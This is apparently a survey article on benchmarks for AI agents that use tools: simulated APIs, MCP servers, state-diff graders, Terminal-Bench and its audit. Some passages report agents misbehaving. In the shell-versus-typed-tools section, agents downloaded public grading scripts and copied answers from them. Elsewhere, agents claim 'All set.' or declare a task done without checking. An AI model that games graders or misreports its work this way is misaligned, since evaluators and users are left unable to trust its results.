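| Known APIs, few training examples | 86.3 | 14.8 | 8.74 | 3.92 |
| New APIs, successful calls | 35.6 | 13.4 | 6.86 | 5.93 |
| New APIs, failed calls | 89.9 | 10.7 | 8.28 | 2.06 |

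MirrorAPI is far ahead on APIs it was trained on. On successful calls to new APIs, its lead in the ratings shrinks to less than a point, and o1-preview, a reasoning model not trained for this task, got a higher rating (7.67) but a much lower BLEU score (19.2). A response can fit the documentation well and still differ from what the service would have returned.

MirrorAPI probably scores high on failed calls to new APIs because error messages are formulaic. GPT-4o's low score on the same calls is more worrying because it suggests that a model not trained to simulate APIs often returns something very different from the real error, perhaps a normal-looking result.

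In another test, further training on actual API traffic raised MirrorAPI's BLEU score from 27.1 to 84.9. The test used 200 calls from StableToolBench's own store, and the training used other calls from that store.

In the most direct test, which used 158 new whole tasks, agents scored about the same with MirrorAPI as with the real APIs, and considerably lower when GPT-4o simulated them. This is good evidence that MirrorAPI simulates working tools well, but Guo and colleagues had removed every task that involved an unavailable tool. They also acknowledge that MirrorAPI doesn't address connection problems and similar failures.

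If a benchmark's tools never fail, agents get no credit for coping with failure, which can change which agents score well. In the original StableToolBench, depth-first search raised GPT-3.5's average score from 46.6% to 63.0%. With the further-trained MirrorAPI, GPT-4o scored 32.0% in a single chain and 30.9% with depth-first search. The two comparisons use different agents and graders, so they don't match exactly, but Guo and colleagues suggest that retrying helped less because fewer tools failed.

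### EnvSimBench: testing the simulators

MirrorAPI sees one request at a time and has no record of what the agent changed earlier. EnvSimBench takes memory out of the problem by giving the simulator the complete current state s along with the call and the tool's code. In each of its 400 test cases, drawn from 167 small environments, the model returns a reply and a list of changes Δ̂, and the benchmark works out the predicted new state:

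ŝ′ = Apply(s, Δ̂)

The predicted state ŝ′ counts as correct only if it equals the state that the real code produced. The benchmark scores the reply separately, also by exact match.

The seven models' overall accuracy of 10% to 23% on changed states hides large differences, which Liu and colleagues break down by the number of values that the call changes:

| Values changed | Correct new states, lowest to highest model |
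|---|---|
| 0 | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 4 | 6–30% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 6 | 0–8% |
| 7–12 | 4–28% |

The recovery in the last row comes from repetitive changes, such as marking ten consecutive days in a booking calendar as blocked. The simulators fail most on calls that change different kinds of values in several places. In one case, returning a piece of equipment should have updated four fields and created a log entry. Most of the models left out the log entry, and the one that created it gave it the wrong identifier. In failed calls that involved three or more changes and should have added something new, the models left out new items 68% to 79% of the time.

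Values that depend on the clock explain only part of this, since they occur in 23% to 28% of the failures with three or more changes. Even with extended reasoning, the models got only 19% to 25% of the changed states right. Liu and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model for the task. Its overall state accuracy was 45.3%, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven other models, but its accuracy was only 2% on calls that change five values.

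Simulators also return false errors. When one call submitted three valid wildlife observations, DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within one minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Three other models rejected latitudes such as 38.75 as invalid. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to mark a task as completed because it was "already completed", although the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress. An agent facing such a simulator could waste its remaining calls trying to correct a valid latitude, and the benchmark would count this as the agent's failure.

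### MCP-Persona: simulated tools written as code

EnvSimBench asks a model to predict what a program would do, although running the program would show this directly. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead has a language model write each simulated tool once, as Python code that then handles every call. Its 173 tasks use personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and Lark, a workplace suite with chat and calendars. The real versions of these tools need user accounts, which makes them awkward to share as a test.

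To learn how the real tools behave, Wang and colleagues set up test accounts and wrote valid calls for each tool. A language model then turned these into invalid calls, with wrong data types, missing fields, out-of-range numbers or contradictory parameters. The team ran both kinds on the real servers and gave the responses to a language model, which wrote a function for each tool:

f : (C_current, x) → (C_new, y)

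Here x is the call, y is the response and C is the stored data, such as users, chats and calendar events. The code saves C after each change, so if an agent creates a meeting and then lists the calendar events, the list includes the meeting.

Wang and colleagues checked the 14 Lark tools against 50 recorded traces from the real service, half successful and half failed. A simulated call can fail just because the simulation doesn't contain the person it refers to, so they reconstructed the state before each real call and loaded it into the simulator. They compared the result with a simulator based only on the documentation.

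| | Built from real responses | Built from documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Successful calls that also succeed in the simulator | 23 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| Failed calls that also fail in the simulator | 24 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Agreement on success or failure | 94% | 58% |
| Text overlap with the real response (BLEU, 0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.23 |

The documentation-based simulator accepted 8 of the 25 bad calls and rejected 13 of the 25 good ones, so it did only slightly better than chance. The other simulator made three mistakes in total. Because the test used only 50 traces from one application, the second simulator's true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 98%.

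The evidence on error messages is weaker. Wang and colleagues say the documentation-based simulator returns generic errors, while theirs reproduces the server's specific codes and formats. But they average their similarity scores over all 50 responses, successful and failed, and don't report how many error messages were right. A simulated error could match nearly every word of the real one and still contain the wrong code, which may be the one detail the agent needs to fix its call.

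### Which uses the evidence supports

The best argument for LLM simulators is that writing the applications by hand takes so much work. AppWorld, a benchmark with hand-written applications, took 14 months and roughly 100,000 lines of code, according to Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*. In their own benchmark, built at PayPal, language models simulate the tools and keep a written record of the state. A language-model judge found that the simulated tools made up information in only 1.33% of cases, though the rate rose steadily as the team removed facts from the scenarios. *State-Grounded Multi-Agent Synthetic Data Generation for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) also treats an explicit record of the state as essential, because an account invented in one response can affect the rest of a conversation.

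The 1.33% seems to conflict with EnvSimBench, where models got most changed states wrong, because the two benchmarks count different errors. PayPal's judge checks for information that the scenario doesn't support, so it can miss a log entry that the simulator failed to create. EnvSimBench counts the missing entry, but it also marks a prediction wrong if a timestamp is off by half a minute. EnvSimBench is probably too strict for a short customer-service conversation, but the low PayPal figure is more misleading for a benchmark that grades the final state, particularly since a language model also produces the record of that state.

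*Gecko* (2026) tests how simulated tools affect grading. A language model judged whether agents had solved BFCL's basic multi-turn tasks, using runs with either the benchmark's own tools or simulated ones. It recognized 96.7% of the successes with the original tools and 91.3% with the simulated ones, and 87.5% of the failures in both cases. Grading with simulated tools is therefore accurate enough for a quick check during development, but not for distinguishing two agents whose scores differ by a few points.

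LLM simulators are therefore a reasonable choice for tools that only look things up, especially with recorded responses to fall back on. Chuang and colleagues point out that simulators also let developers try out an agent before the tools exist. Neither use requires the simulator to track many changes.

Actions that change data, such as bookings and payments, are best simulated by code that stores state and is checked against the real service where possible. Such code matters even more in tests of recovery, where the agent's next step depends on whether a bad call fails and what the error message contains. If a simulator accepts the bad call, the agent has no error to recover from. It is safer to decide in advance which calls fail and with what message, and have ordinary code return those errors.

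Even a well-coded simulated API can only imitate behavior that somebody has observed, and the service's owner can change that behavior the next day. Some benchmarks need the service as it is today, such as BFCL's web-search tasks and those that use live MCP servers, so their results will drift as the service changes.

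## Real services behind a common protocol: MCPMark and MCP-Atlas

Benchmarks that test agents on real services often connect the agents to those services through MCP servers. An MCP server can run in a container on the tester's computer while the service it connects to, such as GitHub, runs on the internet. A benchmark with "real servers" can therefore depend on outside companies. ComplexMCP also uses MCP, but with mock applications instead of real services.

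Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPMark*, gave agents 127 tasks on five servers:

| Server | What the agent works on | Tools | Tasks | Where the service runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filesystem | Files and folders | 14 | 30 | Locally |
| Notion | Notes and simple databases | 19 | 28 | Live, on Notion's computers |
| Playwright | Web pages in an automated browser | 21 | 25 | Mostly locally |
| GitHub | Code projects | 94 | 23 | Live, on GitHub's computers |
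| PostgreSQL | A relational database | 9 | 21 | Locally |

None of the servers is dedicated to builds, though some GitHub tasks involve automatic checks that GitHub runs on new code.

### How MCPMark prepares and checks a task

The tasks start from 38 prepared states. For PostgreSQL, the tester starts the database in a container and imports sample data. For GitHub, the tester can import saved projects into an organization set aside for the tests. Notion needs one area for the original templates and another for the agent to work in, each with its own access key (eval-sys, *MCPMark*, project code page). After each run, the harness restores the starting state.

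Ten experts wrote the tasks with help from AI agents, and each task took three to five hours to write. Each task's verifier is a script averaging about 210 lines. The experts also altered the finished environment by hand to make sure the script rejected wrong results.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPMark*, the later conference version, illustrate the process with a résumé stored in Notion. The user wants the agent to delete an outdated project, add a new one, put a divider, a heading and a paragraph after the projects, and add a section with at least three skills below "Interest". The agent searches for the page, lists its contents, updates the project database and adds new text. The script then checks the page:

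| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| New project added | Pass |
| Outdated project deleted | Pass |
| Skills section below "Interest" | Pass |
| Divider, heading and paragraph after the projects | Fail, not found |
| At least three skills | Fail, only one |

The agent fails the task, although its closing message begins "All set." In most MCPMark failures, as in this one, the run ends normally but the result is wrong. This accounts for more than 80% of GPT-5's failures with high reasoning effort. Other failures have a visible cause, such as the agent running out of turns or giving up.

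### Scores by service

At release, GPT-5 with medium reasoning effort scored highest, with a pass@1 of 52.56% and a pass^4 of 33.86%. The table shows pass@1 for each service, in percent, for six of the 20 models.

| Model | Files | GitHub | Notion | Browser | PostgreSQL | All | All, pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.5 | 47.8 | 42.0 | 43.0 | 76.2 | 52.6 | 33.9 |
| Grok 4 | 50.8 | 14.1 | 2.7 | 35.0 | 58.3 | 31.7 | 18.1 |
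| Claude Opus 4.1 | 33.3 | 21.7 | 35.7 | 24.0 | 33.3 | 29.9 | Run once |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 21.4 | 26.0 | 53.6 | 28.2 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 Coder Plus | 13.3 | 19.6 | 19.6 | 30.0 | 47.6 | 24.8 | 12.6 |
| GLM-4.5 | 7.5 | 22.8 | 21.4 | 13.0 | 14.3 | 15.6 | 6.3 |

Reliability also differs between services. GPT-5's average scores on GitHub and Notion are close, but its GitHub results are much less consistent. In four attempts at each task, it solved 15 of the 23 GitHub tasks at least once but only 4 every time. On Notion, it solved 14 of 28 at least once and 9 every time.

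These models date from 2025, and scores have risen a lot since. In June 2026 the highest of seven MCPMark scores on LLM Stats was 81.1%, for Kimi K2.7 Code. MCPMark has an easier 50-task edition, so a newer score can be compared with GPT-5's 52.56% only if it comes from the full set.

### Why some services are harder

Most models did better on local services than on GitHub and Notion. Wu and colleagues think training data probably explains the gap. A developer can easily set up thousands of practice databases, but recording realistic work on a live service is slow and expensive.

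MCPMark argues that reasoning makes up for missing practice with a service. GPT-5's GitHub score rose from 27.2% with low reasoning effort to 50.0% with high effort, while its PostgreSQL score hardly moved. But the smaller GPT-5 mini shows the opposite pattern. More reasoning raised its PostgreSQL score from 14.3% to 66.7% and its GitHub score only from 8.7% to 19.6%.

An experiment in the same paper poses a bigger problem for the explanation. Wu and colleagues kept the tasks and the model (Claude Sonnet 4) but replaced the official GitHub and Notion servers with ones from another company, KlavisAI. The score rose from 16.3% to 31.5% on GitHub and from 21.4% to 34.8% on Notion. Both new scores are higher than the model's 27.5% on local files. The model's training was the same throughout, so the design of the server, including its tool descriptions and error messages, must explain a large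 part of the gap. The harness also affects scores. GPT-5 scored 52.6% in MCPMark's simple loop but 36.2% in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a benchmark with copies of four business services, provides better evidence that familiarity matters. One of the services, the file-storage service Box, introduced shared collections called hubs in July 2025, after the training cutoffs of most of the tested models. Without documentation, the models averaged 54.1 out of 100 on the 13 tasks about hubs and 73.1 on the 35 other Box tasks. Documentation raised the hub scores by 19.0 points and the others by only 3.4. The larger gain on hub tasks suggests that unfamiliarity lowered those scores, though the tasks may also be harder.

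Training data therefore probably explains some of the differences between services in MCPMark's scores, but the scores don't show how much is due to training data and how much to server design. The services also have different tasks, and nobody has shown that a typical Notion task is as hard as a typical database task.

### MCP-Atlas: finding the right tools

MCPMark gives the agent one server at a time. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) also tests whether the agent can find the right tool. It has 1,000 tasks, 36 servers and 220 tools for jobs such as web search, maps, office work, coding and financial data. Nearly all (98.6%) of the tasks need at least two servers. MCP-Atlas is much larger than earlier benchmarks on real servers, such as MCP-Universe, which has 231 tasks on 11 servers.

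The request never names a server or tool. For each task, the agent gets 6 to 37 tools, about 15 on average. It needs about four of them, and the rest are distractors that look plausible but don't help with the task.

In one example, the user asks for the abstract of a 2024 paper by Jane Castleman on advertising controls, and for the start date and locality of the company campaign with the highest engagement rate. The agent needs three tools, one to search for papers and two to find and query a Notion database. The nine distractors include other Notion tools, Slack searches and a tool that reads a stored knowledge graph.

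A language model grades the final answer against a list of claims, one at a time. Each claim scores 1 if the answer covers it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all. For a task with m claims,

coverage = (score₁ + … + scoreₘ) / m

and the agent passes if coverage is at least 0.75. The example has five claims:

1. The paper exists and has a certain title.
2. Its abstract has a certain text.
3. Three campaigns tie for the highest engagement rate, at 15%.
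4. They started on three given dates.
5. Their localities are National, International and International.

GLM-4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaigns in the knowledge graph, where it found only data about a construction company. It scored (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.4 and failed. An agent that found the right database but reported only one of the tied campaigns might get 1, 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Its coverage would be 0.6, so it would fail too.

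This method gives full credit for any route to the right answer, but an agent can pass a four-claim task with one claim completely wrong. Raising the pass mark to 0.90 lowers the score of the best model in the paper, Meta's Muse Spark, from 82.2% to 71.2%. The grader also checks only the answer, so it can't detect whether the agent changed something in Notion or Slack along the way.

### Natural failures and what goes wrong

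The faults in MCP-Atlas come from the live services themselves and are not injected. A service with a rate limit rejects further calls for a while after receiving too many. A schema mismatch occurs when the names or formats in a call or reply differ from those the receiving software accepts, for example after an update. Services also split long results into pages, so an agent that reads only the first page can miss records without seeing an error. Other errors are temporary and go away by themselves.

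Bandi and colleagues had a language model assign a main cause to each of about 6,900 failures by 20 models:

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Stopped before finishing all the steps | 18.7% |
| Misunderstood the task | 15.1% |
| Combined correct results wrongly | 12.0% |
| Never called a tool | 10.5% |
| Did not adapt after a tool error | 10.3% |
| Chose a tool that could not help | 9.0% |
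| Misread a tool's output | 7.6% |
| Called the right tool with wrong parameters | 6.9% |
| Stated a fact that no tool had returned | 4.1% |
| Reasoned wrongly from correct data | 4.1% |
| Ignored a condition in the request | 1.7% |

Four of these causes concern tool calls, and together they account for 36.7% of failures. The rest are mistakes in understanding, reasoning or finishing the task. The mix changes quickly between model generations. Stopping early caused 36.3% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures but 3.8% of Claude Opus 4.7's. For Opus 4.7, the most common cause was combining correct results wrongly, at 25.0%.

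Bandi and colleagues don't report how many runs hit a tool error and still succeeded, so the 10.3% for failing to adapt doesn't show how often agents recovered. The share could be low because agents recovered well or because they rarely saw errors.

On 25 October 2026, Muse Spark 1.1 led Scale AI's MCP-Atlas leaderboard with 88.1%. Claude Fable 5.1 had 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 had 85.8%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of these three is uncertain.

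Some of the rise in scores since the first results comes from changes to the test. In April 2026 Scale AI upgraded the grading model, added retries for temporary tool errors and replaced a limit of 20 turns with one of 100 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.5, which had led the old ranking with 62.3%, scored 69.8% afterward. Because Scale AI made these changes together, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the retries.

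### Agent-Diff: comparing the state before and after

Agent-Diff replaces live services with copies that keep the same interfaces. It has 224 tasks on Slack, Box, Google Calendar and Linear, a project-management service. The agent writes short programs that send requests to these services, and the harness redirects the requests to the copies, which run in containers.

Slack's code isn't public, so nobody can put Slack itself in a container. Pysklo and colleagues instead wrote mocks from public documentation and compared their behavior with that of the real services. The mocks only need to match the real services on the requests that the tasks call for, so an agent that tries something unusual may get a reply that the real service would not have given.

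Each service stores its state in database tables. The harness saves all the tables before and after the run and computes three sets of differences:

added = records that exist only after the run

deleted = records that existed only before it

changed = records with the same identifier but different contents

Each task has a list of required changes, plus fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. If every difference matches a required change or an ignored field, the run is clean. The task score is

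score = clean × number of required changes made

where clean is 1 or 0. The agent passes only if the run is clean and it made all the required changes.

In one Box task, the user has two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis. The agent has to delete the misfiled copy and tag the other one if it mentions Argentina. The required changes are one deletion and one update. Suppose the agent makes both but also deletes an old folder it mistakes for clutter. The comparison finds a deletion that isn't required, so the agent scores 0 out of 2. A verifier that checked only for the two requested changes would have given it full marks.

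MCPMark's scripts don't offer the same guarantee. An agent that completed the résumé but also erased the user's work history would pass the five checks in the example. The script would catch the damage only if its author had thought to check for it. When a script compares everything, its author has to list the allowed changes instead of guessing what might go wrong.

Like the state checks in BFCL and ComplexMCP, the comparison can miss actions that leave no trace in the final state, such as posting a message in the wrong Slack channel and then deleting it. The rule can also be too strict, since a harmless extra, such as a temporary folder, makes the agent fail the whole task.

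Without documentation, DeepSeek V3.2 did best of nine models, passing 76% of the tasks, and Llama 4 Scout did worst with 29%. Agent-Diff also reports partial-credit scores, but the overall scores are inconsistent with the scores for each service. If the overall score is a weighted average of the service scores, Linear must have more than half of the total weight to produce Qwen3-VL's score, but at most a fifth to produce Grok 4.1 Fast's. Small differences between services in these results are therefore not very reliable.

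### Repeatability, real data and blame

| | MCPMark | MCP-Atlas | Agent-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Good for local services; GitHub and Notion can change | Fixed server versions and stored data, but live sources drift | Same starting state and same service code every time |
| Risk to real data | Real GitHub and Notion accounts, kept separate for tests | Restricted containers, but some services need the tester's own account | None; requests never reach the real services |
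| Blaming the agent for a service failure | Difficult on GitHub and Notion | Difficult | Easy, but natural outages don't occur |

Bandi and colleagues expect a few MCP-Atlas tasks to become impossible or trivial as services change, and they plan to re-score models when they notice this. They also warn that testers who connect private accounts could expose sensitive data. MCPMark relies mainly on a separate account for protection. If a tester entered the key to a company's Notion workspace by mistake, the agent would edit that workspace.

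The hardest part of testing how agents recover from errors is deciding whether the agent caused the error. Suppose GitHub refuses an agent's request because of a rate limit. The agent may have sent dozens of unnecessary calls, another test on the same account may have used up the allowance, or GitHub may have lowered the limit. The error message can be the same in all three cases, but the agent is at fault only in the first.

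Both live benchmarks limit how much such errors affect the score. eval-sys recommends spreading GitHub calls over several accounts, and its harness automatically reruns tasks that fail with a known temporary error. MCP-Atlas allows up to five retries per task and gives the model a summary of the errors. This makes comparisons between models fairer but removes some situations in which an agent would have to recover without help. MCP-Atlas also has no way to reward the right response when a service stays down, so an agent that correctly reports that it can't reach Slack gets no credit for the claims that depend on Slack.

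Agent-Diff runs agents on copies of services, so unless a copy has a bug, an error nearly always results from the agent's own request. Pysklo and colleagues used a language model to label the errors in 4,032 runs and the agents' responses to them. Runs in which the agent looked up the correct value tended to score higher, while runs in which it repeated the same call tended to score lower. The result for repeated calls may not hold for live services, where some errors are temporary. Agents waited and tried again in only 0.3% of runs, probably because the copies gave them little reason to.

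When an agent gets an error in a live benchmark, a simple program could send the same type of request to help testers identify the cause more reliably. If that request also failed, the service would be the likely cause, and testers could then judge the agent on how it responded to the error.

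## Real software in containers: Terminal-Bench

Unlike GitHub, a compiler, a database or a Python installation can be put in a container. Terminal-Bench, a joint project of Stanford University and the Laude Institute, runs such software in containers and gives the agent a Linux terminal to work in. The first version came out in May 2025 and version 2.0 in November. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) describes version 2.0 as harder and better checked. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) calls Terminal-Bench the standard benchmark for agents in terminals.

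### The five parts of a task

Each task in version 2.0 has five parts:

1. an instruction in plain language
2. a container image, which is a saved file system with the task's software and files already in place
3. a reference solution, written by a person, which shows that the task is possible
4. tests that run after the agent stops
5. limits on time, memory and processor cores

The tests look only at the final state of the container, so the agent may use any commands it likes.

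In the task caffe-cifar-10, the agent must compile Caffe, an old deep-learning framework, and use it to train a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. A typical run would use all four tool families. The agent would download source code and libraries, edit a configuration file, compile, start the training and read the accuracy from a log.

Compilation is the risky step because build programs often start one compiler process per processor core, and a container may report all of the host computer's cores even if it can use only a little of the host's memory. If the container reports 64 cores and each process needs half a gigabyte, the build needs 32 GB. If the memory limit is 4 GB, the operating system kills the build. This is a state error, since the agent assumes resources that it doesn't have. The agent can recover by compiling with fewer processes, but the slower build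 uses more of the time limit.

Agents passed this task in 5.0% of attempts. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an audit of version 2.0, found that the task's instruction and tests disagreed and that its resource limits were too tight. The auditors helped repair everything except the reference solution, and the pass rate rose to 69.2%. Because the repairs were all made together, their individual effects are unknown.

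### 89 tasks in 16 categories

Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* lists the tasks by category:

| Category | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Software engineering | 26 |
| System administration | 9 |
| Scientific computing, security, data science | 8 each |
| Debugging, file operations | 5 each |
| Model training, mathematics, data processing | 4 each |
| Machine learning | 3 |
| Games, personal assistant, optimization, data querying, video processing | 1 each |

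Each of the five file-operation tasks is worth 20 points within the category but only about one point of the total score. An agent that solves four of them could plausibly have a true success rate on such tasks between about 30% and 99%.

The categories also group tasks by subject rather than by tool. Builds have no category, so build-pov-ray counts as software engineering and build-cython-ext as debugging. Network calls have no category either, although many tasks need them. The total score is therefore a reasonable measure of general skill in a terminal, but readers can learn little from it about any single tool family. Measuring how well agents compile unfamiliar projects, for example, requires a separate benchmark, such as Build-Bench.

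### One shell instead of many tools

Terminal-Bench comes with a simple agent called Terminus 2, which any model can use. It types keystrokes into a single terminal session that stays open for the whole task, as *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes. A shell, usually Bash, reads these commands. The agent uses the shell for files, builds, network calls and parsing, so readers of a log can no longer tell which family a call belongs to from the tool name.

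One call can use several families. In the task from the first section, a single line could pick the newest log, search it for the number of failed records and pass the result to curl, a program that sends web requests. By default, the shell reports only whether the last program in the chain succeeded. If the search finds nothing, curl sends an empty message and the line still counts as a success. The failed search is then a silent fault, though it would have been explicit in a separate call.

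The open session also keeps its state between commands. If the agent changes folders and doesn't account for it, a later command can delete or overwrite the wrong file.

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared a shell with typed tools, which are named functions with fixed arguments, on two other benchmarks. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company and had 174 tasks in this experiment. APEX-Agents has 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law. The table shows average scores in percent.

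| Agent's tools | TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Shell | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
| Programs that can call only the typed tools | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |

The shell also reduced the cost per task on TheAgentCompany, from $1.20 to $0.37 for Opus 4.8 and from $0.66 to $0.56 for GPT-5.5.

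However, the two sets of tools didn't give the agent the same abilities. TheAgentCompany has no typed tools for language models, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60, which don't cover everything a shell can reach. During development, agents with a shell downloaded the benchmark's public grading scripts and took answers from them until the researchers blocked access.

*The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared six sets of tools with roughly equal abilities. Three models each made ten attempts at 65 programming tasks with each set. One set had only Bash, and another added small tools for searching, viewing and editing files, all of which Bash could already do. Average success rates were similar across the sets. This suggests that much of the gap on TheAgentCompany came from what the shell made possible rather than from the form of the calls.

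The small tools did make agents more consistent. Pass^9 rose from 2.0% to 9.4% for Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest of the three models, and from 25.2% to 28.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Xu and colleagues think this is because agents issued fewer malformed commands and made fewer broken edits. A benchmark that offers only a shell may therefore underrate how reliable a weak model would be with better tools.

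### Which commands agents run, and which fail

*Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) recorded the tool calls that two mid-sized open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, made in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each model ran with and without extended reasoning. Claude Code has separate tools for reading and editing files, but Bash still accounted for 53% to 80% of calls on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

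The commands inside these calls were varied. For Gemma with reasoning, 65.5% of them fell outside the 12 most common kinds. The software couldn't classify a few of these, but others ran compilers, package installers, Git and video converters.

Yuan and colleagues report which tools failed most often on three other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, 7% to 8% of Qwen's Bash calls failed, compared with 31% to 40% of Gemma's. Not every failure is a mistake, since a program that runs tests normally returns an error when it finds a bug. But some models clearly got stuck. On a data-analysis benchmark, Gemma without reasoning tried to edit files 2,757 times and failed 95.4% of the time. It averaged 109 turns per task there, compared with 18 with reasoning.

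The stronger models in Mak and colleagues' experiment failed less. With only a shell, about 92% of their calls on TheAgentCompany returned success, nearly the same share as with typed tools. The shell's true failure rate is probably higher, because the median call contained four commands and only the call's overall result was counted. After a failed call, the next one began with the same command 76% of the time. These could be corrections or blind retries, but exact repeats made up only 0.3% of all calls, so most agents seem to have changed something.

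When agents had only typed tools, they failed mostly because they left work incomplete or couldn't access something they needed. When they had a shell, their most common failure was declaring the task done without checking.

### What the audit found

Before releasing version 2.0, the Terminal-Bench team had people and language models review the tasks, and it also looked for ways to cheat. Users still filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks within months.

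Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to sort through the problems. One agent collected each task's files, records of earlier runs and users' complaints. Another identified the fault and drafted a repair, and a third ran the reference solution and challenged the diagnosis. Human maintainers made the final decisions.

The criteria build on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025 and which covers task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means a pass shows the agent did the task. Buchanan and colleagues turned these two properties into a short list of faults, each linked to a likely repair.

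They found that 28 of the 89 tasks needed repair:

| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 28 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and tests disagree | 16 | 57% | Tests required an unchanged database file, but the instruction didn't mention this |
| Task drift | 12 | 43% | Software packages, public services or web content changed after the release |
| Environment problem | 8 | 29% | Too little memory to compile Caffe |

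Eight tasks had two kinds of fault, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The classification depends partly on judgment. The project's announcement, Terminal-Bench (2026), lists nine drifted tasks instead of 12, although Buchanan led both the release and the audit.

The AI agents were useful for finding tasks that might be faulty, but not for deciding whether they were. Their reported accuracy implies that they flagged 20 of the 28 faulty tasks, plus about 15 tasks that got no repair. This overstates their accuracy, since the same agents had helped choose the 28. Cheap models were especially poor at recognizing drift. Rerunning the reference solution worked better, because every case of drift had broken it.

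When an instruction and its tests disagree, either one can be changed. In an earlier set of repairs, the AI company Z.ai edited the instructions to say what the tests check. Version 2.1, released in May 2026 with all 28 repairs, more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. Changing the tests seems better because a more detailed instruction can give away part of the answer. For environment problems, the rule was to give the reference solution at least 1.5 times the resources it needs.

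### How the repairs changed scores and ranks

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and harness on versions 2.0 and 2.1. The rankings were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.958 (1 would mean an identical order), and no agent moved more than three places. The largest gain was 12 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, but the typical gain was much smaller. On the best-fit line, an agent that scores 50% on version 2.0 scores about 54% on version 2.1.

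A few tasks account for most of the change:

| Task | Fault | Pass rate, 2.0 | Pass rate, 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Disagreement | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Disagreement, environment | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | Disagreement | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | Disagreement, environment | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | Disagreement | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| compile-compcert | Environment | 45.0% | 48.3% |
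| overfull-hbox | Drift | 53.3% | 36.7% |

The first five tasks alone add about 3.4 points to the average score. In many of these failures, the tests rejected a valid solution. But in the last task, a broken build left the tests without the correct answers, so they accepted wrong ones.

The repairs helped strong agents most. Of the 28 repaired tasks, 19 were hard, and fixing a hard task doesn't help an agent that still can't solve it. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower after the repairs.

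### More time closes the gap between harnesses

More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 timed out. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code, though each harness ran different models.

Buchanan and colleagues gave these agents up to 32 times the normal time limit, which turns 15 minutes into eight hours. With the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus 2. With the longest limits, most of this gap disappeared, and the gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank from 30 points to 5. This suggests that Terminus 2 had lowered the scores mainly by slowing the models down.

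The time limit, like the memory limits that Anthropic tested, is part of what the benchmark measures, so it matters when comparing any two scores. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in Terminus 2, and readers can't tell from the table alone whether the five-point difference reflects speed or skill.

Tight time limits also penalize agents that can recover from errors, especially in builds. If a compilation fails 10 minutes into a 15-minute limit, an agent that understands the error still has no time for a second full attempt, so it scores zero, the same as an agent that learned nothing from the error.

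Running real software also causes failures outside the agent's control. When Buchanan and colleagues analyzed why attempts failed, they excluded about 27% of the original runs because of problems such as crashed containers, login errors and interruptions at the model's provider.

### Versions 3.0 and 4.0

Version 3.0, also from 2026, replaced the old tasks with 74 harder ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 78.9% to 21.1%, so the gap between the two models grew from 4.9 to 12.7 points.

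The tests now run in a separate container. When the agent stops, the harness saves the files the agent produced and copies them into that container. The agent can no longer tamper with the tests, and the team can regrade the saved files if it later fixes a test.

Version 4.0 gives every task a limit of eight hours. The Terminal-Bench team chose the resources for this version by first running the tasks with far more than they needed, then looking for a setting that didn't affect scores. The strongest models now rarely run out of time. But speed no longer improves the score, so an agent that takes seven hours to fix a build gets the same credit as one that takes ten minutes.

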